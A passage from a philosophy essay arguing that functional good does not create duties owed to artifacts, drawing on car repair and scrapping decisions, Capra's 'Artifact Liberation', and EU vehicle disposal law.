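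A seller who promises a serviced car owes the buyer more than a safe car. If Ann promises fresh oil and a new air filter and provides neither, she has broken her word even if the car is roadworthy. She can still have the work done or offer the buyer the price of a service. If he takes the money, she has settled with him, although the oil is still dirty.

Bad brakes endanger other people as well as the buyer. Subject to some qualifications, section 75 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* prohibits supplying an unroadworthy motor vehicle, which includes selling it or offering to sell it. A buyer might accept bad brakes for 300 pounds off the price, but he cannot accept the risk on behalf of a cyclist in front of him.

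A seller can also wrong a buyer without doing anything bad for the car. Winding back the odometer leaves the engine as it was but deceives the buyer about how far the car has travelled. The Brussels Times reports that the EU's provisional deal would give people buying used vehicles the right to request a record of past odometer readings.

### A gearbox that costs more than the car is worth

We might still have missed a further duty, one owed to the car. We can look for it in an ordinary decision about money. In an example with invented figures, a car would be worth 1,500 pounds in working order, but its gearbox has failed, and fitting a new one would cost 2,500 pounds. A scrapyard offers 200 pounds for the car as it stands.

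Repairing the car would cost the owner 2,500 pounds. Scrapping it and buying a similar working car for 1,500 pounds would cost her 1,300, because the scrapyard would pay her 200. She would therefore save 1,200 pounds by scrapping the old car.

The new gearbox would be good for the old car in Korsgaard's functional sense, since the car cannot do its work without one. Yet almost everyone would agree that the owner may scrap the car, and being able to get another one for less is a perfectly good reason to do so. Some dog owners cannot afford a vet's bill of 2,500 pounds, and we may not blame them for refusing treatment. But if the dog cost 1,500 pounds, "I can get another one for less" would be a chilling reason to refuse, because getting another dog does nothing for the one that needs treatment.

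If functional good created duties, people other than the car's owner would have them too. A breaker's yard might do wrong whenever it took a working part from one car to repair another, or it would at least have to weigh the first car's loss against the second car's gain. Someone with a drawer full of old phones would have to keep repairing them indefinitely as they wore out, even if nobody wanted to use them.

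European legislators, by contrast, adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738*, on the design and disposal of vehicles, in July 2026. It provides for dismantlers to remove certain parts for reuse and recycling before a vehicle is shredded. Manufacturers must also continue to design new types of car so that at least 85 per cent of their mass is reusable or recyclable. Legislators would be unlikely to ask manufacturers to make cars easier to take apart if they thought cars had a claim to stay in one piece.

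The same legislators do want to stop people from writing off repairable cars too early, which they say causes unnecessary waste, economic inefficiency and an undue burden on owners. They also say that a motor caravan should not count as an end-of-life vehicle while it continues to serve as housing, so a camper van that will never move again need not be dismantled while someone lives in it.

Neglecting a broken car for long enough may oblige its owner to give it up. A Council of the EU paper from before the regulation's adoption describes how an expert would identify the repairs a doubtful vehicle needed to be roadworthy again. The owner would then have five years to carry them out before the car counted as an end-of-life vehicle, which has to go to an authorised facility for treatment. This requirement would make little sense as a remedy for a wrong done to the car.

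A defender of the car can answer that the duty to repair it is real but weak, and that saving 1,200 pounds outweighs it. But someone who rightly sets aside a real duty usually still has something to make up for or regret. If Ann misses a friend's wedding because she has to take her father to hospital, she does the right thing, but she still owes her friend an explanation. If she cannot afford to treat her dog, she can't explain this to the dog, but she will feel sorry for it. The owner who scraps her car has nothing to make up for. She may be sad to see it go, particularly if she learned to drive in it, but her sadness is about losing something that mattered to her.

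### The bicycle's right to pumped-up tyres

In *Artifact Liberation*, a 2014 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Capra considers whether we might owe things to artifacts. He suggests that a bicycle may have a right to pumped-up tyres and a right not to have sticks thrown in its spokes, and that a bottle opener may have a duty to help us open bottles. He may not be entirely serious, since he also asks whether there should be an Artifact Liberation League, but his argument still needs an answer. It starts from the claim that functions create norms. On this view, for example, if we use a hammer for anything, we ought to drive nails with it.

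Capra imagines an opponent who replies that the maker's intentions are distant history and have no authority over what we do with the hammer today. McShane similarly points out that the origin of a part is a fact about the past. But this does not show that the maker's intentions create no duties today, because many duties come from the past. A seller's earlier promise, for example, still binds her when the buyer collects the car.

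The seller's case differs because she made her promise *to* someone, who can rely on it, hold her to it or release her from it. The bicycle's maker intended it to have inflated tyres but made it no promise. Capra's opponent should therefore say that the maker's intentions never gave the bicycle a claim, however recently he formed them.

The norm Capra starts from also protects the bicycle less than he suggests. It requires only that when we use a bicycle, we use it in a certain way, so we can comply by leaving it in the shed with flat tyres, just as Ann can comply with the Road Traffic Act by leaving her car in the barn. A conditional norm like this also does not forbid locking a hammer in a dark cupboard for years, which Capra calls abuse.

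We may have to treat a thing in a certain way without owing it to the thing. Chess players ought to move their bishops diagonally, but a player who cheats wrongs her opponent, not the bishop. Capra says that we ought to open bottles with bottle openers and not pick our teeth with them, and immediately adds that we owe this to the bottle openers. He needs an argument for this second claim.

Capra's liberationist compares artifacts to slaves. People once thought that any rights connected with slaves derived from the rights of their owners, and they made moral progress when they recognised that slaves had rights of their own. The liberationist argues that we would make similar progress by recognising that artifacts have rights that don't derive from those of their makers. But as Himma said of Floridi's appeal to history, one extension of moral concern does not justify the next.

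The comparison also undermines Capra's conclusion. Liberation freed slaves from purposes that other people had imposed on them. But Capra proposes that a bottle opener has a right to serve only the purpose its makers gave it. A slave whose only right was to do the work his owner had bought him for would not be free. If a bottle opener had interests of its own, we would expect them to conflict at least sometimes with what we wanted it to do.

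Capra's most persuasive example is a sculpture used as a doorstop. He says this jars and that one "almost feels sorry for the sculpture". Its being used for something other than its function cannot fully explain this reaction, because bricks are for building and nobody feels sorry for a brick that holds a door open. We are more likely bothered because the sculpture is a fine piece of work, or because it deserves more attention than anyone gives a doorstop. These can be reasons to take care of a thing even if we owe it nothing.

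### Waste, workmanship, beauty and attachment

Avoiding waste is a reason of this kind, and it often favours repair. According to the European Union regulation, car manufacturing uses large amounts of aluminium, steel and plastic, and making a vehicle could come to have a larger environmental footprint than using it. But avoiding waste gives us no reason to keep every car whole. The owner of the car with the failed gearbox wastes less by fitting a sound one from a wreck than by buying a new one, even though the wreck loses a working part. If she scraps her car, the same concern gives the breaker a reason to reuse whatever still works. Avoiding waste benefits people who would otherwise have to pay for new parts or live with the pollution, although the owner may not owe it to any of them in particular.

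Respect for workmanship can give us more reason to maintain one car than another with the same functional needs. Suppose a craftsman spent two years building one car by hand, while robots assembled another in a day. Both now need an oil change. Many people would think it worse to let the hand-built car rot, because of the skill that went into it. While the craftsman is alive, we may owe him some respect for his work. After his death, someone who lets the car rot may fail to appreciate a fine achievement without wronging anybody.

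This kind of respect can also be a reason not to improve a car. New seats might be safer and more comfortable than the ones the craftsman stitched, but fitting them would remove some of his best work. Maintaining an old thing therefore involves deciding what to keep. Philosophers of technology have recently given maintenance more attention, notably in *Maintenance and Philosophy of Technology*, a 2024 collection edited by Mark Thomas Young and Mark Coeckelbergh.

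Later generations can also come to see a car as beautiful or historically important. Rollins (2020), in *On Cars as Art*, discusses the Jaguar E-type, which Enzo Ferrari called the most beautiful car ever made when it appeared in 1961. Decades later, the Museum of Modern Art in New York put one on display. Rollins describes a common pattern in which a style first looks new and interesting, then familiar and old-fashioned, and finally becomes a classic. He emphasises how people perceive a design as they and their surroundings change, and does not think beauty explains the pattern. He says a car can be a classic only if people see it as one.

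Rollins adds that market forces may help, because collectors can call a style rare once few examples remain. Owners who scrapped their old Jaguars may have given everyone else more reason to look after the rest, since what happened to any particular E-type would matter less if every owner had kept theirs in perfect order.

The keeper of a historically important car may still have a serious duty to maintain it. If it is the last of its kind and she lets it rust away, people who would have wanted to see or study it, including some not yet born, lose something irreplaceable. She would be maintaining it for their sake rather than its own, as in Feinberg's example of the Taj Mahal.

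European law mostly helps such a keeper by making exceptions for her. The European Union's 2014 directive lets member states decide how often to test vehicles of historical interest, on the grounds that these vehicles conserve the heritage of their period and are hardly used on public roads. The 2026 regulation exempts them from its disposal rules. If a state no longer considers a car historically interesting, those rules apply to it again, even if the car has not changed.

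Her duty might require her to leave the car broken. Suppose its failed gearbox is the only surviving example of an experimental design, and nobody can repair the gearbox without replacing most of its parts. A modern gearbox would get the car moving and would be good for it in the functional sense, but a historian might still ask her to leave the old one in place.

An owner can also have a reason to maintain an ordinary car that nobody else values. In *Owning an Older, No-Longer-New, Used Car*, Evans (2020) describes his attachment to his twenty-year-old SUV. It is scratched, dented and uneconomical, but he cannot let it go, mainly because it is so familiar. He can operate it without looking, whereas he would have to hunt for the controls in a new or rented car. He no longer worries about scratches but wants the car to run well, and when it begins to drift to the right, he plans to have this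 checked at its next service.

Someone as attached to a car as Evans might well pay 2,500 pounds for a gearbox, even if he could buy a similar car for 1,300. He would not be making a mistake, because the similar car would not be the one he knew. So a person can reasonably refuse to replace a thing even if it has no good of its own, and the contrast between the dog and the car cannot depend on whether the owner would accept a replacement. But the car owner's reason for paying lasts only as long as his attachment, whereas a dog still needs its operation when its owner has grown tired of it.
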